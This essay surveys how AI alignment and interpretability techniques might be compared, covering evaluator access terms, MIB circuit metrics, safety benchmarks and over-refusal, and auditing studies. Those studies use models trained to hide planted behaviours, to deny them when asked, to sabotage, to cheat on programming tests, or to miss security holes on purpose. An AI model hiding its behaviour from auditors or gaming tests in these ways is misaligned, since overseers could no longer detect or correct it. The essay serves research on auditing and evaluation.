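On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations made a more ambitious demand. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), responds to public calls by the heads of several AI companies, among them Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, to bring outside evaluators into their firms. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want all frontier AI companies, the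 ones that build the most capable models, to do this, and they set out five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. Companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff.
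- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy.
- Companies may not retaliate, through lawsuits or loss of funding, over unflattering results or a reasonable choice of methods.
- Evaluators should have the access that senior employees doing comparable work have, including private conversations with staff.

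The condition about several organisations comes closest to an intercomparison, since it would produce a published spread of expert conclusions about one company's systems. Protecting evaluators' choice of methods makes comparison harder, because if two evaluators used different methods and reached different conclusions, readers would not know whether the methods or the judgements explained the gap. The signatories aim to make assessments credible rather than comparable, and they call embedded evaluation a complement to wider access for independent researchers. They also want conditions like theirs to become standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 document sets out such terms, and some evaluators have begun to use it.

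Several signatories lead organisations that carry out evaluations, so they too have an interest in the outcome. Their demand for independence is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 consortium, in which developers would be members alongside the evaluators. The division of labour in climate science suggests a compromise, in which participants use their expertise to run their own techniques but leave most of the analysis, and the final judgement, to outsiders. This depends on open results, but companies own much of what an alignment comparison would need.

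### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much variety is worth giving up for clarity, but much of it depends on facts that people could check.

The most basic question is whether groups with different techniques can report one quantity that all of them accept as relevant to their work. If they can, even for a narrow task, then Kuhn's argument doesn't apply to that task, though it still applies to the rest of the field. If the only available quantities suit a single school, the people who want to wait are right for now. A related question is whether results on a shared model carry over to other models. Steam could calibrate thermometers everywhere because at a stated pressure it behaves the same way in London and Paris, but nobody can assume that results on a model with a planted flaw will hold for other models.

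A few joint exercises could show whether alignment researchers can find out why their results disagree. Birge could trace much of one discrepancy to the way people had processed their data, whereas chemists before Dalton would have been unable to find the cause.

Two groups of sceptics expect a common protocol to do harm. Defenders of variety predict that researchers will drop approaches that score badly, while advocates of outside testing predict that participants will tune their techniques to the test. If either group is right, the effect should be visible in fields that have had common tests for some years. It would also help to know how much better techniques perform when their inventors apply them than when other people do. If the difference is small, participants can reasonably run the comparison themselves and save the cost of an independent body.

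The remaining questions are practical. Alignment groups may decline to join even a well-designed comparison if it takes up their time and brings them little credit. Companies may also refuse to give rivals or outsiders enough access to the models that matter most, which would limit any comparison to models that are already public.

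## Can groups agree on what to measure and how to report it?

Interpretability researchers already have common metrics for one narrow job, finding the parts of a language model that carry out a given task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks, AI models and scoring and uses a test set that participants cannot see. Alignment training has no equally developed standard. Its techniques are compared on several measures, and a technique can rank first on one and last on another.

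### Finding circuits

A language model is a network of components arranged in layers, each passing numbers to later ones. A circuit is a set of these components, with the connections between them, that carries out most of the computation for one task. In the most studied example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". MIB uses this task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. It includes the first two because researchers had studied them heavily, and the other two because they had hardly been studied.

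MIB tests a proposed circuit by running the model on a second, slightly different input and copying the activity of all the components outside the circuit from that run into the original one. If the circuit is responsible for the model's answer, the answer should hardly change. What the test measures depends on the second input. If that input replaces a name with a random one, for example, the test measures only whether the model can tell the right name from a random name. MIB therefore fixes the second input for every item.

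The score is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the answer that would be right for the second input. From it the organisers calculate faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty score) ÷ (full model score − empty score)

The empty score comes from a run that overwrites every component. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model.

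Suppose the full model scores 4 and the empty one 0. A circuit that scores 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75, and one that scores 5 has a faithfulness of 1.25. The second circuit outscores the full model because it leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. It is the better choice for someone looking for the parts that help with the task, but someone who wants to explain what the model does would rate the two circuits equally, because both are 0.25 away from the full model's faithfulness of 1. Mueller and colleagues point out that earlier studies had used faithfulness for both purposes, and that some had searched for circuits with one purpose in mind and scored them for the other.

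MIB scores the two purposes separately. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and 0 is best. Using many sizes stops a group from reporting only the size at which its method does best.

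The formula for the area gives large circuits most of the weight. Half of the total comes from circuits with between half and all of the connections, and only a tenth from circuits with less than 10 per cent. A method that recovers the full behaviour with 1 per cent of the connections would have a CMD of about 0.01, and one that needs 10 per cent would have a CMD of about 0.07. Most interpretability researchers would consider this tenfold difference in circuit size large, but it changes the CMD by only about 0.06. By comparison, a method that recovered nothing until it included the whole network would score 0.75, and MIB's randomly chosen circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75. A protocol could make differences between small circuits easier to see by spacing the sizes logarithmically, or by asking groups to submit the whole curve.

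The most direct way to find a circuit is to overwrite one connection at a time and record how much the answer changes, but this requires a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together from the model's gradients, which measure how quickly the answer changes as each component's activity changes. EAP-IG, a refined version that makes the estimate in several small steps, did best on average on both metrics. Surprisingly, it often beat the exact calculation that it approximates. On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen-2.5, a small model, EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.02 and the exact method 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method did worse because they could only run it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time when they may matter in combination.

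The choice of metric affected the rankings below first place. UGS, a method that learns which connections it can remove without changing the model's behaviour, was close to the top on CMD but less competitive on CPR. Methods that select whole components did poorly, probably because MIB counts all of a component's outgoing connections when measuring size.

### Finding causal variables

The other half of MIB tests methods for locating causal variables, which are intermediate quantities in a proposed account of how the model reaches its answer. A person adding 17 and 25, for example, carries a 1 from the units column, and the model may do something similar. To check, the organisers run the model on 30 + 47, which involves no carry, and copy the activity that supposedly represents the carry into the run on 17 + 25. If the account is right and the method has found the right activity, the model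 should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

The methods differ in how they break up the model's activity, which at any point in the network is a list of numbers. The simplest use the individual numbers, or dimensions. Sparse autoencoders re-express the list as a few active features, which are supposed to be more meaningful. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the combination of numbers that best fits the proposed variable. The table shows average scores across layers for one variable, the position of the correct answer among the four choices, on the easier science questions.

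| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 | 74 |
| Selected principal components | 64 | 72 |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 63 | 69 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 54 | 55 |
| Whole list, nothing selected | 43 | 47 |

DAS came first on most of the tasks, but it trains directly on the quantity that MIB scores. Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that don't. Sparse autoencoder features generally did no better than ordinary dimensions and often did worse. However, the test requires a method to locate a variable that a researcher has already named, and people often use sparse autoencoders to look for things nobody has thought of.

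The rankings also call for caution because the winning methods on both halves came from earlier papers led by some of MIB's 23 authors, so the complaint about inventors running the main test applies here too. But the organisers published their data and code, and anyone can submit a rival method for scoring on the hidden test set. A later shared task invited other groups to do so.

On the carrying task, all the methods scored at chance on Gemma-2 and only slightly above it on Llama-3.1. Perhaps none of the methods is good enough, or perhaps these models do not carry, but the scores would be the same in either case. Kuhn describes chemists before Dalton as being in a similar position. MIB does not force every group to describe a concept as a single direction, which was a concern raised earlier. Groups can submit non-linear features, and the organisers test only whether swapping them has the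 predicted effect.

A group can also win on MIB by identifying the right components without explaining what any of them does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tried to score explanations. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had built from known programs, so the correct role of each of the 163 components was known. AI agents ran experiments on the components, assigned each to one of five roles and described it in words. The best agent chose the right role 79 per cent of the time, but the best score for the written descriptions was only 0.59 out of 1. Two AI judges marked the descriptions and agreed fairly well with human markers. Ordinary models have no known program to check explanations against, and agents may simply recall what published papers have said about a well-known circuit.

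### Comparing ways of training a model to behave

For alignment training, the closest thing to MIB is an IBM framework described in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025). The team applied several techniques to the same three base models, which had no alignment training. They measured detection of harmful answers, quality of the corrected answers, computational efficiency and resistance to attack. Three of the techniques were aligners, separate models that read another model's answer and rewrite it if necessary.

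IBM's own entry, granite-aligner, produced the best answers, but a buyer who chose it on quality scores alone would have got the weakest of the three aligners against attack. One panel of AI judges preferred its version to the original about 99 per cent of the time. The standard instruction-trained version of Llama scored 95 to 99 per cent, depending on the question set, and a rival called ethical-aligner scored 33 to 63 per cent. Ethical-aligner resisted attacks best, however. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (maximally harmful), it averaged 0.05 to 0.06 under attack across the three base models, compared with 0.13 to 0.27 for granite-aligner. On the Llama base model, granite-aligner did slightly worse under attack than no aligner at all.

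It was also hard to get the techniques to produce a common quantity. Granite-aligner classifies an answer as harmful or not before correcting it, but the other two only rewrite. Azmat and colleagues therefore inferred a verdict from the amount of rewriting, counting an answer as judged safe if the aligner left it mostly unchanged. Ethical-aligner rewrites nearly everything, so under this rule nearly every answer counted as flagged. On one test set it caught up to 99 per cent of the harmful answers, but only 57 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures are weak evidence of whether ethical-aligner can recognise harm, because it was not built to give a verdict.

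The quality scores also depend on the judges. Azmat and colleagues used two panels of three AI models each. The first panel chose the answer that was free of harm, and the second consisted of reward models, which score each answer's overall quality. On questions about common misconceptions, the instruction-trained Llama ranked second of five techniques with the first panel and fourth with the second. Agreement within the panels was weak, at 0.28 and 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Azmat and colleagues chose not to combine their dimensions into one index because normalised quality and safety scores might not represent the same level of performance.

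Could a protocol at least use the field's existing safety benchmarks? Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined eight of them, with 5,255 questions put to as many as 192 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and estimates them all from the pattern of answers:

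probability of a safe answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent. When ability is one unit above difficulty, it is 62 per cent if a is 0.5 and 88 per cent if a is 2. The higher a is, the more sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for a few underlying factors that would account for the differences. For the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 and three 77. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model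 answers harmless requests that look suspicious.

Five of the eight benchmarks are described as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and only one tests whether it refuses too much. A training technique that made a model refuse indiscriminately would therefore probably raise the average score across all eight. The benchmarks' names also don't reliably indicate what they measure. For example, Do-Not-Answer, described as a refusal test, grouped with a test of truthfulness.

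The third factor is the least certain. One standard method of choosing the number of factors gave two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly decide between two and three. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are also the only two scored by searching answers for particular strings. Some of what they have in common may therefore come from the scoring method, much as differing definitions explained part of the atmospheric models' disagreement about cloud cover.

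In the study, three fixed tests of 25 questions each estimated the three abilities with somewhat less error than random questions did, although the advantage was tiny for contextual harm. For several single benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit the model were enough to estimate the full score. Short tests like these could greatly reduce the testing needed for an intercomparison of dozens of trained models, each with several random seeds. However, they would share any faults of the long tests and would need recalibrating for new models.

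### From a model to a product

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, object to testing models by themselves. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (instructions, memory, tools and user interface) and C is the context, such as who uses it and who supervises. For example, of two medical assistants built on the same model, one might answer a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other has to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. Patients would be safer with the second, but a test of the model alone would not show the difference.

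Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders rate 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction with users. None of the benchmarks scored whether a model helps the user check its answer, and only one even partly covered whether the user can steer how the model works.

The second study gave three models 15 questions under four sets of instructions, and coders rated the 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them. One set told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer. With those instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping the user check rose from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33, and Llama-4-Scout's fell from 1.25 to 0.50.

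The logical point is correct but narrower than the title suggests. A test of a model can't support a conclusion about a product, but a comparison of techniques can hold the scaffolding fixed and show which technique works better under it. The transcript study raises a harder problem because it suggests that the same scaffolding can affect models differently, so a technique that wins with one set of instructions might lose with another. The evidence is thin because each average above comes from 12 transcripts, and Claude's improvement came from instructions that asked for almost exactly what the coders were scoring.

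Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend fixed scaffolding for comparisons, and a six-line statement to accompany any claim about alignment:

- the level of the claim: model, single response, interaction or deployment
- how the developers trained the model, which tests they used and the main scores
- which of the eight aspects of interaction the evaluators measured
- the scaffolding, and whether they held it fixed or varied it
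- the users, tasks and supervision that the test assumed
- the combinations of model, scaffolding and context that the evidence covers

"Not measured" is an acceptable entry. A group could complete this within an hour, and it would discourage the most common exaggeration, which is to make a claim about deployment based on a table of single-response scores. Two groups' results would still be comparable only if the groups had made the same choices.

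### When the same test gives different scores

The companies' SWE-bench Verified scores, described earlier, differ in the tasks included, the tools and settings, and the number of attempts. A model that solves 350 tasks, and would fail every task that either company omits, scores 70.0 per cent on the full 500, 71.6 per cent on Anthropic's 489 and 73.4 per cent on OpenAI's 477. That variation could reverse the order of two models a few points apart. The difference in tasks is one of the easier ones to correct, because if the companies published the result for each task, anyone could recalculate the scores on the tasks they had in common.

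The number of attempts is a smaller problem. For a model that averages 70 per cent, chance variation between complete runs has a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. Averaging 5 runs cuts this to 0.9, and averaging 25 cuts it to 0.4, so readers could allow for it if the margin of error were published. Correcting for a planning tool or a different reasoning setting would require running the model again.

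The software that administers a test, called a harness, can matter even more. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Llama model with 65 billion parameters that scored 63.7 on a well-known knowledge test with one harness and 48.8 with another. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, results from nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Readers usually lack the information to explain these differences. In the results the project has collected, model providers disclosed the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, less than a quarter of the time. They named the platform that ran the model in only 2 per cent of cases.

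Every Eval Ever is a common file format for test results, together with a public database. It is the closest thing in AI testing to CMIP's rules for naming variables and labelling files. Each record has five blocks and describes one run of one test.

| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Whether the result comes from a document or directly from a run; whether the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor ran the test |
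| Model | The developer and the model's name; the online platform or local software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, number of samples, the text at which the model stops writing, and similar choices |
| Results | Each score, whether higher or lower is better, the type and range of the scale, the margin of error and the time |
| Individual items (optional) | Each prompt, answer, reference answer and score; for agents, also the record of tool use |

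The note on whether higher is better matters because a score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language and bad on a coding test. In MIB, a higher score is better on one of the two circuit metrics and worse on the other.

The optional block may be the most valuable, because it allows analyses that the original testers didn't plan. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed answers to individual questions for all of their results. They used these answers to detect two kinds of change that an average score would have hidden. To check whether an online service was running the model it claimed to run, they compared answers to 500 questions and correctly identified 13 of 14 models. They also looked for unusual patterns of answers, which exposed at least 80 per cent of the runs in which a model had been told to act with extra caution on only part of a test.

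Contributors to Every Eval Ever can leave most fields blank. Batzner and colleagues chose this so that they could include older results, and by May 2026 the database covered more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks. If two results conflict, as with the Llama model, the database keeps both. A climate project can be stricter because its groups make new runs for it, and an alignment project could be too. An alignment project would also need fields for the technique, the model it was applied to, and the settings and computing time used. Every Eval Ever's section for additional details could hold all of this, but two groups might fill it in differently.

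### Official and company guidance

Governments have started to agree on good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, introduces the first guidance from an international network of government institutes. The members come from nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Union. The guidance is for outside evaluators and has four parts:

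- defining the purpose of a test and choosing benchmarks to suit it
- making evaluations comparable, both in how the model generates its answers and in how the evaluators score them
- improving the prompts and tools step by step until the model shows what it can do
- running the tests, keeping logs and finding errors

The second and third parts conflict. Evaluators who each keep improving the prompts for a different model will end up with different tests. A protocol could settle this by giving every group the same budget for improving prompts, or by asking each group for one result with standard settings and one with its own.

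According to AISI, Canada's institute has written separately that evaluators should be as open as possible about their purpose and methods, but should withhold details such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons and successful ways of breaking a model's safeguards. An alignment intercomparison would need a similar exception.

In November, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommended ways to design, run and report safety tests, based on the company's own experience. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than the last one, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. It distinguishes safety tests, which measure a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, from tests of specific capabilities, and reduces safety tests to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" This is a sensible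 target for a common protocol, but it concerns a single response, which Vishwarupe and colleagues consider too narrow for claims about deployment.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators who work inside companies should see or how they should report what they find.

### What a protocol could require today

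Groups could agree now on how to measure and report circuits. Each group would submit both of MIB's metrics, and the full curve they are computed from, for a fixed set of models. Agreeing on causal variables would be nearly as easy if the protocol listed methods that train on the proposed variable separately from those that don't, and if it treated failure by every method as a sign that the variable may not exist.

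Groups whose techniques look for hidden flaws could report whether they found a flaw that the organisers had planted, how confident they were, and how often they raised a false alarm on a model with no planted flaw. These measures suit methods that otherwise have little in common, and a collection called AuditBench already supplies models with planted flaws.

For alignment training, each group could start from the same base model and report the cost of training and the change in four quantities: refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, truthfulness and resistance to a fixed set of attacks. The organisers should run the tests themselves with one harness, publish each model's answer to every question and avoid combining the four quantities into a single score. People will still disagree about how many unnecessary refusals are worth one prevented harm, but they will be using the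 same figures.

Groups could not agree on a single alignment score, because the techniques improve one good quality while worsening another and there is no agreed way to weigh them. They also could not agree on a score for how well someone has explained an ordinary model, because the right answer is unknown. They can report behaviour in deployment only for a named product and a named group of users. The hardest thing to measure is how a model behaves when it does not treat the situation as a test, since every quantity in this list comes from a test.

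## Which AI models would every group work on?

The organisers of an alignment intercomparison would probably need several shared models, because techniques differ in the access they require. Some need only outputs, the model's replies to a tester's messages. Interpretability methods also need activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Techniques that retrain a model need its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and enough computing power to change them. A company can sell access to outputs over the internet while keeping the activations and weights private. Open models, whose developers publish the weights, allow all three kinds of access.

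| Shared model | What participants could do with it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Small open model, up to about 10 billion parameters | Everything, on one graphics processor (GPU) | The files never change, but newer models soon overtake it |
| Large open model, with hundreds of billions | Everything in principle, but often only outputs in practice | It starts closer to the best models, so it stays relevant for longer |
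| Model organism | The same as with the model underneath | It ages with that model, and someone has to plant the flaw again in a successor |
| A company's own model | Outputs for outsiders, everything for staff | The company may replace it within months and can withdraw it |

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) were limited by the size of large open models. They tried a wide range of techniques on two Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, chosen because each fits on one GPU. On three much bigger models, including Qwen3.5-397B, they dropped every technique that needed the weights or activations. A protocol built on models of that size would exclude many academic groups unless the organisers lent them computers, as PCMDI did in the first atmospheric project.

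Proprietary models probably go out of date fastest. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, and a follow-up in August used Opus 4.8. With an open model, a later group can at least repeat an old test exactly. Organisers could keep one old model in every round, much as CMIP has kept the AMIP experiment, so that readers could tell whether results improved because the techniques were better or because the newer models were easier to align.

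Companies can also plant flaws in their own models to test whether their auditors find them. In one exercise at Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three overt saboteurs and did not flag two benign models. Five models are a small sample, and a subtle saboteur would be harder to catch. Outsiders could not repeat the exercise without the company's consent.

### AuditBench

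*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is the best-developed set of model organisms for comparing auditing techniques. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each trained to play a fictional AI called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours are easy to spot, such as flattering every user or getting steadily more peppy as a conversation goes on. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to anyone who works at Anthropic.

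Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which another AI acted out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, so the documents described the model's flaw without demonstrating it.

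Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used one AI to extract confessions from a model role-playing the behaviour, and another to rewrite the replies without the confessions. Half of the models learned only to imitate the rewritten replies. The other half trained with a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions, and these models revealed the behaviour less often. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession make 56 models.

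An investigator agent then examines each one to find the hidden behaviour. The agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), it submits ten guesses. Another AI model counts the investigation as a success if any guess describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model in each of 13 configurations, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The agent, its instructions and its budget stay the same throughout, so a difference in success should come from the tool.

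Three of the tools change the format of a conversation. Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second AI writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the replies. Petri, an automated auditing program, supplies summaries of test conversations it has already held with the target.

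| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Outputs | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Outputs | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Outputs | 51.6 |
| None | Outputs | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Outputs | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri summaries | Outputs | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3 |

Honesty steering adds numbers to the activations to push the model towards candour. It hurt the agent's results because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead. Four other tools that used activations sometimes helped: a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates activations partway through the network into words) and activation oracles (AI models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). For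 one version that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

The agent did best with tools that use only a model's outputs. The comparison was not quite even, though, so I am wary of concluding that a model's internals are uninformative.

One call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 replies, and the tools' output does not count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques were no better than plain chat. Part of the gain may therefore come from trying more prompts, so a fairer protocol would give every tool the same computing budget.

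The results also depend on the agent's skill. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent examined a version of the model that cheats on programming tests, sparse autoencoders revealed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. If it does, the same tools could rank differently.

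### The ranking depends on who built the models

Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained on transcripts and given KTO. That gap is wider than the one between plain chat and the best tool.

Scaffolded text completion scored 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on the two groups of document-trained models. Since all four groups are the same size, its overall score of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the two transcript-trained groups. The gap is probably because the tool has a model continue a document, and the document-trained models had been trained on 40,000 documents about their own flaw. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and the best tool added 2.1 percentage points.

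Tools using activations raised success on average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on KTO-trained models. If organisers had built only one of these groups, their choice would have determined whether they reported that the tools help or hurt. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 models with the weaker training, which may account for some of the difference.

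In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) more carefully isolated the effect of how a quirk is trained into a model. They used seven training recipes to plant three harmless quirks in two small open models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training until versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, which AuditBench does not do. The versions still differed greatly in how easily interpretability methods could expose the quirk. A recipe that hid one quirk well often failed to hide another, or to hide the same one in a different base model. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is not a good explanation for these differences.

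The quirk was usually hardest to identify in models that had acquired it less directly. Szablewski and colleagues trained some models by introducing the quirk during a stage of the base model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. Others learned it by imitating the answers of a model from a different family that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 per cent in those trained by imitation. All of these models have only about a billion parameters, and the study ranks training recipes, not auditing techniques. Combined with AuditBench, the study is still a strong reason not to let one team build all the shared models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use many construction methods and match the strength of the quirk across them.

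### Planted flaws and natural ones

If two planted flaws can differ this much, a planted flaw may differ even more from one that arises by accident. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages unrelated to the organism's training and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When translated into words, this difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the words included "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

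The method requires the original model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real frontier models have no clean counterpart, and that the methods they tested generally did worse without one. In a joint project built on Llama, any participant could download the original, so organisers who wanted to forbid the comparison would have to rely on a rule, as AIMIP did to keep its test years out of training.

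Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. When Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant, mixing was much less reliable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and neither harder nor easier in the other four.

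The main argument for planted flaws is that somebody knows the right answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses them because, with natural misalignment, the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control.

Others are trying to make the organisms more realistic. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, want builders to check that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations look normal on unrelated prompts. They applied these checks to 80 published organisms trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The organisms had kept 86 per cent of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47 per cent for the naturalness of their reasoning. One remedy is to blend the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

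blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

In one medical model with a planted age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as common as before. Medical accuracy recovered as q fell, but below some point the bias also became less common.

Wang and colleagues found that damage to a model does not always make its flaw easier to find, so organisers cannot assume that scores on damaged models are upper limits. In 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens exposed the quirk more readily when a model had kept more of its general knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' own medical models, racial bias was easier to detect when a model had stayed more accurate, while gender bias was harder to detect when a model had kept more of its chat quality. These are correlations, and something else about the training could explain them.

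Models with hidden knowledge are especially hard to build. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that deliberately miss difficult security holes in software while still finding easy ones. The main model's general ability stayed close to that of the original model. But none of the models could reliably describe the difficult holes they were meant to conceal, partly because the original model couldn't reliably find them either.

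Casademunt and colleagues use open models that Chinese developers have trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so they don't have to plant anything. The models often refuse to answer or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. The testbed has 90 questions with more than 1,500 facts to look for, which an uncensored model supplied and another model checked. Training one of the two Qwen models on general honesty data, with nothing about the censored subjects, raised the share of facts recovered over ten attempts from 26 to 73 per cent.

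Raw text completion was among the best techniques here, as it was on AuditBench. User sampling, whose scaffolded form came second on AuditBench, did worse here than simply asking the question. This mismatch doesn't prove that results from planted flaws are misleading, because AuditBench's agent has to discover what the flaw is, whereas here the tester already knows the subject. But AuditBench's table alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a technique for this job.

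Censorship is also natural only in a limited sense, because developers put it there on purpose, though not as a test for auditors. A flaw that nobody intended might look different. A protocol could include both intended and unintended flaws and report the results separately. Techniques that do well on both would deserve more trust than one that does best on only one kind.

### From small models to large ones

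Experiments on small models take little compute, so each group can run many of them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, shows how much a group can try on such models. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each failure, every method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, the same target model and the same tests, so the study was close to an intercomparison with AI agents as participants. Across all the runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods, or roughly 800 GPU-hours of training.

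For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five public benchmarks. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents could not neglect any benchmark. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also ran the best methods on larger models.

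| Failure | Gap closed (%) | Developed on | Repeated on | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96 | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | 82 | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79 | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
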